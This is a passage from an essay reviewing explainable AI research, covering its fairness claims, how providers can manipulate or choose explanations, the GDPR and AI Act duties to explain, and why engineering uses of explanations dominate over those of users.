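Newman's claim that XAI neglects user understanding is too broad when applied to research on professional and lay users. Few papers that propose a method test it on users, but there is still a substantial amount of research on them. In the 2024 collection of experiments, 172 of the 370 results came from conditions in which people received an explanation. Some explanations help people predict simple models, and people like many of them, but there is little sign that people make better decisions with explanations than with just the system's answer and a confidence score.

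That failure may not be permanent. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Few professionals would learn to use any tool under those conditions, and a loan officer who saw how hundreds of explained decisions turned out might do better. An experiment that randomly assigned both explanations and feedback over several months would be more useful than another dozen short ones.

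Research on whether explanations help has neglected the people affected by decisions. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, the participants took advice from the system and made the final decision. Hardly any of this research therefore shows whether an explanation would help someone subject to a decision, such as a rejected applicant.

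## Do explanations serve fairness, accountability and the law?

The people a decision is about can rarely examine the model themselves, so they depend on regulators, auditors and courts to do it for them. Newman's governance objectives describe what these institutions and the people they protect might want: trust, protection against bias, compliance with the rules, and some say in the decision.

### Seven claims about fairness

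Many people expect explanations to make AI fairer. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey of AI principles in which 26 of the 28 that address explainability also discuss fairness, and treats this as a sign of how closely people link the two. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that XAI "strongly supports" fairness. One of its examples is an interactive explanation tool for loan decisions. Adopting the suggested changes to the model's weights made the model fairer on a measure of disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups. The explanations may have helped people find those changes, but only the comparison of outcomes showed that the changes worked.

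Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed such claims in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They narrowed 1,003 records to 122 articles published since 2016, followed citations until they had 175, and sorted the articles' claims into seven types. Some concern formal fairness, defined by a mathematical criterion, and others concern whether people feel that a system is fair.

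| Claim about explanations | A main objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair in general | A fully transparent model can still be unfair |
| They let people report on formal fairness | A model can give a sensitive feature no weight and still disadvantage a group |
| They reveal the sources of formal unfairness | The analysis assumes an answer to which differences between people are legitimate |
| They help people reduce formal unfairness | Removing a sensitive feature can harm the group it was meant to protect |
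| They inform people's judgement of fairness | The provider can mislead people with a selective explanation |
| They make people feel that AI is fairer | People may feel this about an unfair model |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods give poor cues about when to overrule a model |

Deck and colleagues find many of the claims vague, weakly grounded in any theory of what fairness requires, or poorly matched to what the methods can do. Their survey, whose search ended in September 2022, assesses arguments and does not measure how often explanations fail in practice. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Fairness* (Deck, Schomäcker and Speith, 2024) is more constructive and discusses how explanations could help with each of eight fairness aims at different stages of a system's life.

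The claim about people's feelings is close to Newman's "promote trust". In one experiment that Deck and colleagues review, people's sense of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome favoured them. In another, explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario had led participants to think the model unfair. An organisation that only wants fewer complaints might welcome such results. Deck and colleagues argue that a better aim is for people to consider a system fair if and only if it is fair.

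### Why one decision cannot show a gap between groups

Most formal criteria of group fairness compare proportions. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who would repay:

P(approve | would repay, group A) = P(approve | would repay, group B)

An explanation of one decision contains neither proportion, which is why correct explanations could not reveal the gap in the two-group loan example.

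An attribution of zero for group membership doesn't establish that a model satisfies demographic parity. Suppose that each group has 100 applicants, and that 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves 60 people in A and 40 in B. It satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, whether or not group membership is one of its inputs. To approve equal numbers, the lender would have to apply different standards to the two groups, so a large attribution for group membership doesn't rule out demographic parity.

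Other features can carry the same information, as the district index does in the loan model. Deck and colleagues call this redundant encoding and note that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP do not account for these correlations.

Sometimes a model should use a sensitive feature. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests as predictors of success at college. Suppose two students have the same score, but the poorer one sat the test once without help and the other paid for coaching and sat it three times. The poorer student may well do better at college. A model can allow for this if it has data on the students' backgrounds, but otherwise it will underrate the poorer student. Using an attribution to find and delete the sensitive feature could therefore make the model less fair.

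Attribution is more useful when the rule concerns the inputs. If a lender must not use an applicant's sex, and a faithful attribution gives sex a substantial weight, the regulator has good reason to suspect a breach. Attribution methods compute something much closer to a model's use of an input than to a comparison of outcomes.

Researchers can also apply attribution to whole groups. *Beyond XAI* describes using SHAP values to divide a gap in demographic parity among the input features. An auditor could use this to decide which features to investigate, but the calculation requires data on many people, which no single applicant has.

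Explanations can themselves be unfair. Suppose a simple surrogate matches the original model for 95 per cent of men and 85 per cent of women. Explanations would get the model's decision wrong three times as often for women, even if the decisions were equally good for both. Checking the decisions for bias would not reveal this problem. Deck and colleagues cite research that treats such differences as a form of unfairness, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that they deserve separate study.

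### When the organisation chooses the explanation

An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may not, since the applicant could use the explanation against the bank. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the first context cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that post-hoc methods leave the provider of an explanation so many reasonable choices that it can select one that suits its interests without saying anything false.

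The provider of an explanation can choose the method and its settings. On a standard dataset of German credit applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could give a rejected applicant a counterfactual about her savings and leave out one that would raise awkward questions.

It can also choose which population to compare her with. In the loan example, comparing the applicant only with members of her own group would shrink the district's contribution from −0.06 to −0.02. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out most of the disadvantage of living where her group tends to live.

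A regulator could remove some of this freedom by specifying the method, its settings and the comparison population, but the organisation would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset, and the two gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases. Even when the models agreed about a person, their SHAP explanations could differ. In the German credit data, for a typical individual who had received the same decision from two models, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.

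A dishonest provider can go further and hide a model's bias from LIME and KernelSHAP. Many of the altered inputs these methods use do not resemble real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model can discriminate against real people while behaving innocuously on the artificial inputs. They tested this with data on criminal defendants, US communities and German borrowers, using models that judged real cases solely on race or gender. They report that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important.

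These results show what is possible, but not how often organisations choose flattering explanations, and Bordt and colleagues' figures come from small public datasets. Still, someone who receives a single explanation has little protection. Deck and colleagues cite a formal proof that a person with only one remote explanation cannot detect that the provider has manipulated it.

### What an auditor can check

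An auditor who can run the model on inputs she chooses is in a much stronger position. Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the provider's explanations and use her own data to compare the model's decisions across groups. This test would expose the deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. The model has to discriminate against real people for the bias to have any effect, so the difference would appear in its decisions about realistic applicants.

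*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that post-hoc explanation methods cannot reliably certify a model's fairness if they can only query the model. An auditor with the same access can still estimate each group's approval rate without explanations, if she has representative data and the model she tests is the one in use.

Bordt and colleagues also consider an auditor who has the source code and training data. She could check whether the provider had implemented its explanation method competently, retrain the model and generate alternative explanations. She still could not determine which of several reasonable explanations was correct, so they again advise her to rely on her own tests.

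Bordt and colleagues even call explanations useless once an auditor has access. This seems right for explanations the provider selects, but too strong for those the auditor produces herself, such as attributions that help her trace a gap between groups to a feature. Bordt and colleagues partly accept this. They allow that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, and insist only that she should design them.

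Audits do not replace explanations for individuals, because a lender can treat all groups equally well and still refuse one applicant over a mistake in her file.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain differ in who receives the explanation and what it must contain. Four of the most important are:

| Rule | Who must receive something | What they must receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | A person subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
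| EU AI Act, Article 13 | An organisation that deploys a high-risk system | Enough transparency to interpret and use its output properly, including information on accuracy and limitations |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, on request | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
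| US Regulation B | A person whose credit application a lender refuses | The specific principal reasons |

Few respondents to the 2026 survey of XAI users named compliance as a goal, but banks treat it as a condition of using AI. Whether an explanation method is enough to comply depends on the rule.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions one in a recital, an introductory passage that lacks the binding force of the articles. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that the regulation contained no such general right and that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what the GDPR did require.

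The court largely did so in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost her only €10 a month (SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

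The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, entitles her to a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but not necessarily to the algorithm itself. A complicated formula would not be intelligible to most people. The court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

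Existing methods can therefore help a company comply, but the words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A fluent letter from a language model that has seen only the application and the decision would not comply, and a LIME surrogate that fits the model poorly around this customer probably wouldn't either. The judgment does not specify which of 100 valid counterfactuals a company should send, so the company still has the choice that worried Bordt and colleagues.

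Companies can no longer withhold information just by claiming that it contains a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company making this claim must give the information to an authority or court, which then balances the interests involved. This lets the authority or court examine information that the affected person may not be allowed to see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

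The duty covers only decisions that are solely automated, but it can apply to a credit agency even when another company decides whether to offer the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, in which the court ruled that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The rule may still not cover a decision by a loan officer who seriously considers a score along with other evidence.

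### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies certain uses as high-risk. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček et al., 2025) lists eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 13 concerns the organisations that deploy such systems. For example, an employer that buys software to rank job applicants must be able to interpret the rankings and must receive instructions describing the software's accuracy, limitations and risks.

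Much of this information, such as the error rate for older applicants, comes from testing and documentation. Bordt and colleagues read an earlier draft of Article 13 as requiring transparency rather than explanations as computer scientists use the term. Krutský and colleagues report that people still dispute whether the Act requires XAI methods. An explanation method could help the employer interpret a surprising ranking, but a company that supplied SHAP charts without error rates would not have met Article 13's requirements.

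Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, such as a job applicant, a right to an explanation. It covers systems in the listed areas except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so Article 86 could help people whom the GDPR rule leaves out because a recruiter or loan officer made the final decision.

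A method such as SHAP can supply some of "the main elements of the decision", but it cannot describe the system's role. For that, the employer has to say whether a recruiter read the application, whether she saw the ranking first, and whether she could depart from it. To report these facts about the organisation honestly, the employer needs records of how its staff used the system.

Krutský and colleagues propose choosing explanation methods by application and audience. They want every explanation to be faithful. They also emphasise ease of understanding and useful suggestions for action when the reader is affected by the decision, and robustness and verifiability when the reader is checking it against expert knowledge. They argue for this scheme but have not shown that explanations chosen this way help people contest decisions.

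The Act entered into force in August 2024, but amendments in force since July 2026 have postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. These duties, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter but gives rights only in relation to high-risk systems. There is no established practice yet to show how well Article 86 works.

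### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have given rejected applicants reasons for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually list up to four main factors, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits.

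Feature attribution suits this duty better than it suits the others because a notice is essentially a short ranked list of the factors that counted against the applicant. A lender can read that list from the points on a simple scorecard, but for a complex model it has to choose an attribution method and a baseline, and a poor choice could leave a factor that lowered the applicant's score off the list. The applicant also learns only which factors mattered, not how much those factors would have to change.

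In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders must still give specific reasons when they use a complex algorithm, even if the algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. This duty comes from the regulation, so it would remain even if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

These notices are an exception to the neglect of outsiders that Newman describes. They exist because of the law, not because explanation methods improved. They do little to protect groups from bias, since each notice concerns a single refusal.

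### England's exam grades

Newman's Brookings article argues that explanations lead to trust only alongside testing, evaluation and accountability. It also calls for independent audits and updated liability rules. Her first example is from England, where the pandemic led the government to cancel school exams in 2020. The exams regulator assigned grades using an algorithm that gave weight to each school's past results, so a gifted pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades was unlikely to receive one. Richer schools benefited, and pupils protested in cities around the country.

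The algorithm was simple enough to explain, so a pupil could learn that her school's record had lowered her grade. But knowing this did not make the grade fair or give her a way to show what she could do. The case strongly supports Newman's view that people need more than an explanation.

It also suggests that explanations have more political value than her argument allows. People could protest about the weight given to past results because they knew about it. A great many pupils received their results on the same morning, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days. Rejected borrowers receive their decisions separately, so they cannot easily discover that they share a grievance.

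Testing could have revealed the problem before anyone received a grade. The regulator could have compared how the algorithm affected able pupils at schools with weak and strong records, and asked an independent body to judge whether the difference was acceptable. Testing would not have settled whether a school's history should affect a pupil's grade at all, but that is a question of values, which people can debate without explanations of individual grades.

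### Loomis v. Wisconsin

Newman's second example is *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool's maker kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Newman sees the case as evidence of a gap in accountability, since neither the lack of explanation nor possible racial bias counted as a violation of due process.

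Unlike the pupils, Loomis had no adequate explanation, so his case can't show that one would have been insufficient. It is better evidence that wanting an explanation helps little without a right to one. The Wisconsin court did require that judges receive written warnings about the limitations of such scores. These can make a judge more careful, but they don't tell a defendant whether the tool overestimated his risk.

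An explanation might have let Loomis dispute the weight the tool gave to a particular fact. To argue that the tool was biased, he would have needed its error rates for different groups and a court willing to act on them. Deck and colleagues make a similar point using six components of a fair procedure, drawn from research on organisations. Explanations may help with one component, suppressing bias, but another, the chance to have a mistake corrected, depends on an appeals process.

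Liability would give organisations a reason to look for mistakes before anyone appealed. Krutský and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Martin Ebers, who argues that contract law and the law of civil wrongs can encourage organisations to use XAI because it helps them identify what caused a harm. On this view, organisations investigate more thoroughly when they may have to pay, and those investigations can help courts assign responsibility more accurately.

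### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid many of these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 paper, she argued that post-hoc explanations are always unfaithful to some extent, because an explanation that matched the original model on every input could replace it. An unfaithful explanation is wrong for some people, who may be facing prison or losing their homes. An interpretable model avoids this problem.

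The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate, and Krutský and colleagues say researchers have observed this trade-off in practice. If a more accurate medical model prevents deaths, insisting on a simpler one could lead to avoidable deaths. The size of the trade-off varies, however. Evite and colleagues cite research in finance in which interpretable models performed very well with little loss of accuracy, but note that such models may be less accurate on complex data with many features.

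Others doubt that a readable rule provides enough protection. England's exam algorithm was much simpler than a neural network and still treated pupils unfairly. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a simple model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistakes. An owner can also keep an interpretable model secret, so nobody outside the organisation benefits from its simplicity.

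Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. If several short rules predict repayment about equally well, a lender could still choose the one easiest to defend, though applicants would at least be arguing about the rule the lender used.

These replies weaken the case for a general ban on opaque models, but they do not justify using one wherever it is convenient. For loans, sentencing and other decisions based on a small table of facts, it seems reasonable to require an organisation to compare its model with a good interpretable one and show that the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of clarity. For medical images or long documents, there may be no interpretable model of comparable accuracy, so people have to rely more on testing and audit.

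### Effects on society

Insight into broader effects on society is one of the two things Newman says XAI neglects. It requires information that is not in the model. Suppose ten lenders each reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all ten would reject only about one applicant in ten million. If they all bought the same model and used the same threshold, all ten would reject one in five. An explanation of any one refusal would be the same in both situations, so someone has to find out how many lenders use the model.

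Researchers would also need to know what would have happened without the system. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. To estimate this, it could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below its approval threshold and compare their repayment with the model's predictions. Without such evidence, the lender could keep rejecting reliable borrowers while the model's record among approved applicants still looked good.

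Some effects take years and affect people who never apply for a loan. If a model penalises a district, fewer of its residents can start businesses, the district may become poorer, and the next version of the model may penalise it more. Measuring this would require data on the district over time and a comparison with similar places where lenders did not use the model.

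## Why do engineering objectives come first?

Explanation methods cannot measure a model's effects on society. This limitation, rather than oversight, accounts for part of the imbalance Newman describes, but the rest still needs an explanation.

Newman writes in her Brookings article that machine learning engineers develop and install the techniques, so "not surprisingly" their needs come first, along with companies' wish to avoid legal trouble. Other researchers point to the cost of studying people, technical limits, vague aims and the habits of academic research. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, but some fit the evidence much better than others.

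### Engineers choose the tools

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9 per cent of respondents chose their explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent because it was popular, reasons unrelated to the person who will read the explanation.

Convenience favours engineering uses of explainable AI, even if nobody intends it to. A data scientist can run SHAP or LIME with a few lines of code and get a list of numbers that other data scientists can read. Helping an applicant understand a decision also requires someone to check their file and answer the phone, which no software package provides.

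Advice on choosing a method also favored engineering goals. Liao and colleagues found in 2020 that published guidance addressed data scientists and sorted methods by development stage, such as whether they apply before or after training. This guidance would have been little help to a designer who wanted to know what a loan officer needed.

Managers and clients also influence the choice, though not always in users' favour. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", but it sometimes became a formality. The healthcare organisation in their study learned that its clients would ideally want an explainability score and measures of fairness and robustness. Such a score helps clients compare models but gives a Medicare applicant no information about her form.

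Priorities seem to change when people outside the engineering team can insist on an explanation. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven said explainability was a main requirement in their work, including on projects in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. Five treated it as an extra, and three had not considered it as either. In one medical project, it was a requirement because users wanted to see which features the model relied on.

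Newman proposes that standards and policy guidelines explicitly include the needs of users and affected communities, and that case studies be used to teach developers about those needs. There is little evidence that voluntary guidelines work, but more that legal duties do. American lenders, for example, give rejected applicants reasons because the law requires it. Liao and colleagues' question bank gives designers more say over the choice of method. It can reveal needs that engineers would have missed, as similar questions did in the hospital project, but that isn't evidence that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

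Kareem and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for news organisations. They would start with internal dashboards for engineers and editors because the benefits to readers are uncertain. That may be sensible for a small team, but it would widen the imbalance, at least at first.

### Studies of people are slow

An engineer can often check an explanation within a day, but it takes much longer to find out whether one helps loan officers.

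Suppose a lender's model is right in 84 per cent of cases and officers reject 60 per cent of its wrong recommendations. The lender hopes an explanation will raise that to 70 per cent, and compares officers who see it with officers who don't. A standard formula gives the number of wrong recommendations each group must judge:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.7. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. Each group therefore needs about 350 wrong recommendations, and since only 16 per cent of the model's recommendations are wrong, each has to judge about 2,200 applications. At five minutes per application, the two groups together need roughly 370 hours, and more if each officer judges many cases, because one person's decisions tend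 to resemble each other. The lender could save time by adding wrong recommendations, but the model would then seem less reliable than it is, and officers might learn to distrust it.

A trial of recourse would take longer still, since applicants need months or years to raise their incomes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers run few user studies because these are slower and more expensive than tests without participants, though they describe this as anecdotal. Time and expense are a good explanation for the shortage of user studies but a weaker one for why engineers are the main audience, because researchers also rarely watch engineers use explanations to look for errors. Improving performance is the exception among engineering objectives, because researchers can test it without participants.

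So that evaluation takes fewer resources, Newman recommends standardised metrics that account for context and combine quantitative and qualitative measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a more specific proposal, which is to test automatic measures on people doing a particular task. If the 370-hour study showed that officers caught more errors when explanations named fewer features, developers could use the number of features to screen later versions. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in this direction and accept that such measures cannot fully replace tests with people. A measure that works for loan officers might also fail for applicants.

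Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted datasets in which people have marked the right reasons for each answer. These would make explanations easy to test, but the tests would measure how well explanations agree with people's reasons rather than how faithful they are to the model.

### Technical limits

Bhatt and colleagues found several technical reasons why organisations did not show explanations to users. Some explanations took too long to compute in real time. Counterfactuals were often implausible because changes that could happen in the real world are hard to find, and many techniques used crude approximations. Explanations could also reflect spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data without a causal basis. Experts then did not recognise the reasoning, so some organisations had people evaluate explanations before users saw them.

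Explanations that reveal spurious correlations are more useful to engineers than to users. When a heatmap showed engineers that their cheek detector relied on the mouth, they had found a fault they could fix. A driver who saw the same heatmap would learn only that the car's system relied on the wrong part of the face. This is probably the most convincing technical reason why engineering objectives come first, since it would hold even if every explanation were instant and faithful.

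Users often also want causal information. One chief scientist called causal factors "the holy grail of explainability", and many organisations said they would be keen to use causal explanations if they were available. An engineer can do a lot without them because she is investigating the model, but an applicant wants to know what would happen if she changed jobs.

Slow computation explains less of why engineering objectives come first. It prevented the insurer from showing customers which past drivers had influenced their premiums, but one supplier already provided Shapley values to loan officers, and showing them to applicants would have required no further computation. Bhatt and colleagues also report that many organisations still used older techniques such as logistic regression, probably because they needed simpler models. Explanations of these models can be computed quickly.

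Dhaini and colleagues also heard about poorly maintained software, weaker results in languages other than English, and language models too large for the usual methods. These obstacles make explanations harder for everyone, including engineers, so they do little to explain why engineering objectives come first. The same is true of some problems in newsrooms. Eight of the 15 people whom Kareem and colleagues interviewed had trouble with data or infrastructure, and one data science team consisted of four generalists. A team like that may never produce explanations for readers or explanation tools for its own use.

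Interviewees in the language-processing study suggested faster methods, better-maintained software and a shared open-source platform. The healthcare organisation had made improvements of this kind. It sped up its search for counterfactuals, used the training data to keep them realistic, and let experts rule out impossible changes. Yet its engineers were still listed as the audience, and it still only hoped to explain errors to Medicare applicants. Better methods were apparently not enough to get explanations to applicants, though Bhatt and colleagues interviewed the organisation while it was still developing its software.

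### The risks of disclosure

An explanation can reveal more than its provider intends. Suppose a lender tells the rejected applicant her score of 0.40 and the model's slopes for income, late payments and district, which are 0.004, −0.10 and 0.02. She knows her own details, so she can work out the only missing number:

0.40 − (0.004 × 30) + (0.10 × 2) − (0.02 × 2) = 0.44

A rival lender with this one letter could score any applicant exactly as the original lender does. Copying a neural network would take many more explanations, but Newman warns that explanations can make proprietary models easier to replicate. The designers at IBM also had to balance explainability against protecting proprietary data.

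Customers' privacy is at risk too. Some counterfactual techniques return the nearest training record with the opposite outcome. If a lender sent that record to an applicant, she would see another customer's details. Three organisations raised privacy with Bhatt and colleagues, so the concern was apparently not universal.

Explanations can also provoke complaints. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a loan explanation that might read "55% of the decision was decided by your age". A company that sent this could expect an angry reply and possibly a discrimination claim. In a newsroom, where much less is at stake, one product specialist described the attitude to explaining article lists as "don't poke the bear". People probably underreport this wish to avoid complaints in interviews, because few will tell a researcher that their employer withholds explanations to avoid being sued.

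Newman adds that engineers may lack incentives to share what they find, because information about a model's flaws is sensitive and complex. She notes that users and regulators who learn of a flaw may also want to see a plan to fix it. Disclosure can therefore commit a company to further work that would be optional if the explanation stayed with its engineers.

Newman wants standards to include practical ways of documenting and reducing these risks. Bhatt and colleagues cite one technical protection, a method that produces explanations from a differentially private model, meaning one whose training limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. This may protect other customers, but it does nothing about complaints. European law now lets an authority or court examine trade secrets and balance the interests involved. None of these remedies makes a company want to explain itself, so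 they are likely to work best alongside a duty to do so.

### Explanations without a stated purpose

Newman considers unclear objectives the most important reason organisations struggled to use explanations. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, and that research did not supply one. In the 2026 survey, 38.2 per cent of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, and 44.1 per cent had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

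Engineers can cope with vague aims better than customers can. An engineer with a failing model knows what she wants from an explanation tool and can try another if the first doesn't help. A customer who gets a letter explaining a decision has no other tool to try. If nobody at the company has decided whether the letter should help her appeal, improve her application or simply accept the outcome, she receives whatever the software produces.

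Confusion cannot be the whole cause, though, because one news organisation understood the option of giving readers explanations and decided against it. A data scientist there said his team discussed the idea about twice a year. He knew the techniques existed but thought that few readers would benefit and that explanations would not set the product apart from its competitors.

Bhatt and colleagues recommend that an organisation first identify who will receive an explanation, then ask those people what they would need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction. It should also ask how they will use the explanation, since some will read it once and others will use it to suggest changes to the model. After settling its aims, the organisation should consult the same people again. The advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but Bhatt and colleagues derived it from their interviews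 and did not test it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose specifying who may act on an explanation. A safety expert might see that a model relies on a dangerous rule but have no authority to retrain it. Kareem and colleagues suggest writing requirements for explanations alongside a newsroom's business rules, so that staff can trace when a rule has taken effect. For example, one interviewee's organisation removes political programmes from certain recommendations. If each removal were recorded, an editor could tell that a rule, rather than the model, had removed a programme.

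### What machine learning research rewards

Organisations mostly use methods that began as research papers, and researchers write papers partly to satisfy reviewers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined what influential papers present as desirable, annotating more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

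Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators began with a list of ethical principles and user rights to look for. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no societal need, and only 15 per cent attempted to justify a connection to one. Ninety-eight per cent did not mention possible harm. Over the decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

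These papers concern machine learning in general, so they are only indirect evidence about XAI. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed, but the gap between 96 per cent and zero is too large for that to matter much. A researcher who emphasises performance may also care about users, since a more accurate diagnosis helps a patient. Still, the figures are some evidence of what authors believe they have to say to get published. A researcher who presents an explanation method as a route to better models appeals to the most widely shared value in the field.

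The sample of papers ends in 2019, but the habit seems to have continued. According to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), even papers in the application tracks of the main conferences tend to rely only on standard benchmarks. Papers at a long-running conference on deployed applications, which asks for measurable benefits, typically offer more varied evidence. User studies are also more common at conferences on human-computer interaction. Researchers seem to run the tests that their audience rewards, although those who enjoy studying people may also choose conferences that welcome such work.

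Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on explainability:

| Item | What a paper should have | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise objective, based on the intended use and stakeholders | Circular or undefined goals |
| Falsifiable claims | A claim that some experiment could refute | Claims presented as self-evident |
| Faithfulness | A test that matches the stated objective | A picture offered as proof |
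| Application | A concrete use in the real world | Vague claims such as "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A test with users in the intended setting | Synthetic metrics alone |

They say earlier papers have met each of the checklist's five items, though perhaps no single paper has met all five. They accept a validated automatic measure for the last item when testing with users is impossible. They also want reviewers to give credit for defining a problem or designing an evaluation, because a checklist achieves little if proposing a new method is still the surest way to publish. There is no evidence yet that the checklist changes what researchers do.

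The checklist also might not correct the imbalance between engineers and other audiences, since a paper on debugging could meet all five items with engineers as its only users. It would make it easier to see whom a method serves and whether it works, but funders, reviewers and employers would still have to care about the other audiences.

### Should new methods wait for definitions?

One objection to this agenda is that models are changing too fast for researchers to settle definitions first. Many existing methods may be so misleading that it could be better to try something else than to refine them. New methods can also give practitioners useful results quickly, even without a rigorous basis. In deep learning, researchers discovered successful techniques long before they had a theory of why these worked.

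Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they are not asking anyone to pause work on new methods. By foundations they mean clear goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, rather than theorems about current ones. They also think the comparison with deep learning fails, because deep learning researchers could see accuracy rise on shared benchmarks. XAI has no such measure of progress, so another hundred methods might add to the confusion.

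The reply is persuasive for user understanding and recourse, where benchmarks cannot show whether a method has helped. It is weaker for improving performance, where accuracy scores and a suitable control can show whether the explanations made the difference. Researchers can therefore develop new methods for improving performance before they agree on a definition of explanation. This also helps explain the imbalance, because they can make visible progress on this objective long before they agree on how to measure the others.

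### Perhaps users do not want explanations

Several people in the newsrooms doubted that readers were interested. One engineer said that only one person, a student, asked about his team's recommender in the first year after its launch. A product specialist feared that an explanation beside every recommendation would overload readers. The data scientist whose team kept rejecting the idea recalled that news sites had tried giving readers full control over their recommendations and abandoned it. However, he objected to control because it made it harder for the newsroom to promote important stories, which doesn't show that readers disliked it.

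One enquiry in a year is weak evidence, because readers might not have known that an algorithm chose their articles, or whom to ask. Kareem and colleagues interviewed no readers. Some of their interviewees were open to offering explanations, and one expected the need for them to grow as algorithms took over more of the front page.

Still, the doubters may well be right about news. Kareem and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple, positive explanations when the stakes were low. Someone whose loan application has failed has much more reason to ask why than someone who dislikes a recommended article and can ignore it. In earlier research, members of the public wanted explanations so that they could appeal or improve their credit scores. Low demand could be why news sites lack explanations, but it does not account well for their absence in lending.

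### Indirect benefits and impossible objectives

Engineering might also come first because it helps everyone a model affects. An engineer who stops an X-ray model from relying on a hospital's tag in the image may protect thousands of patients without any of them needing to see a heatmap. If an organisation has the resources for only one use of explanations, engineering could be the best one.

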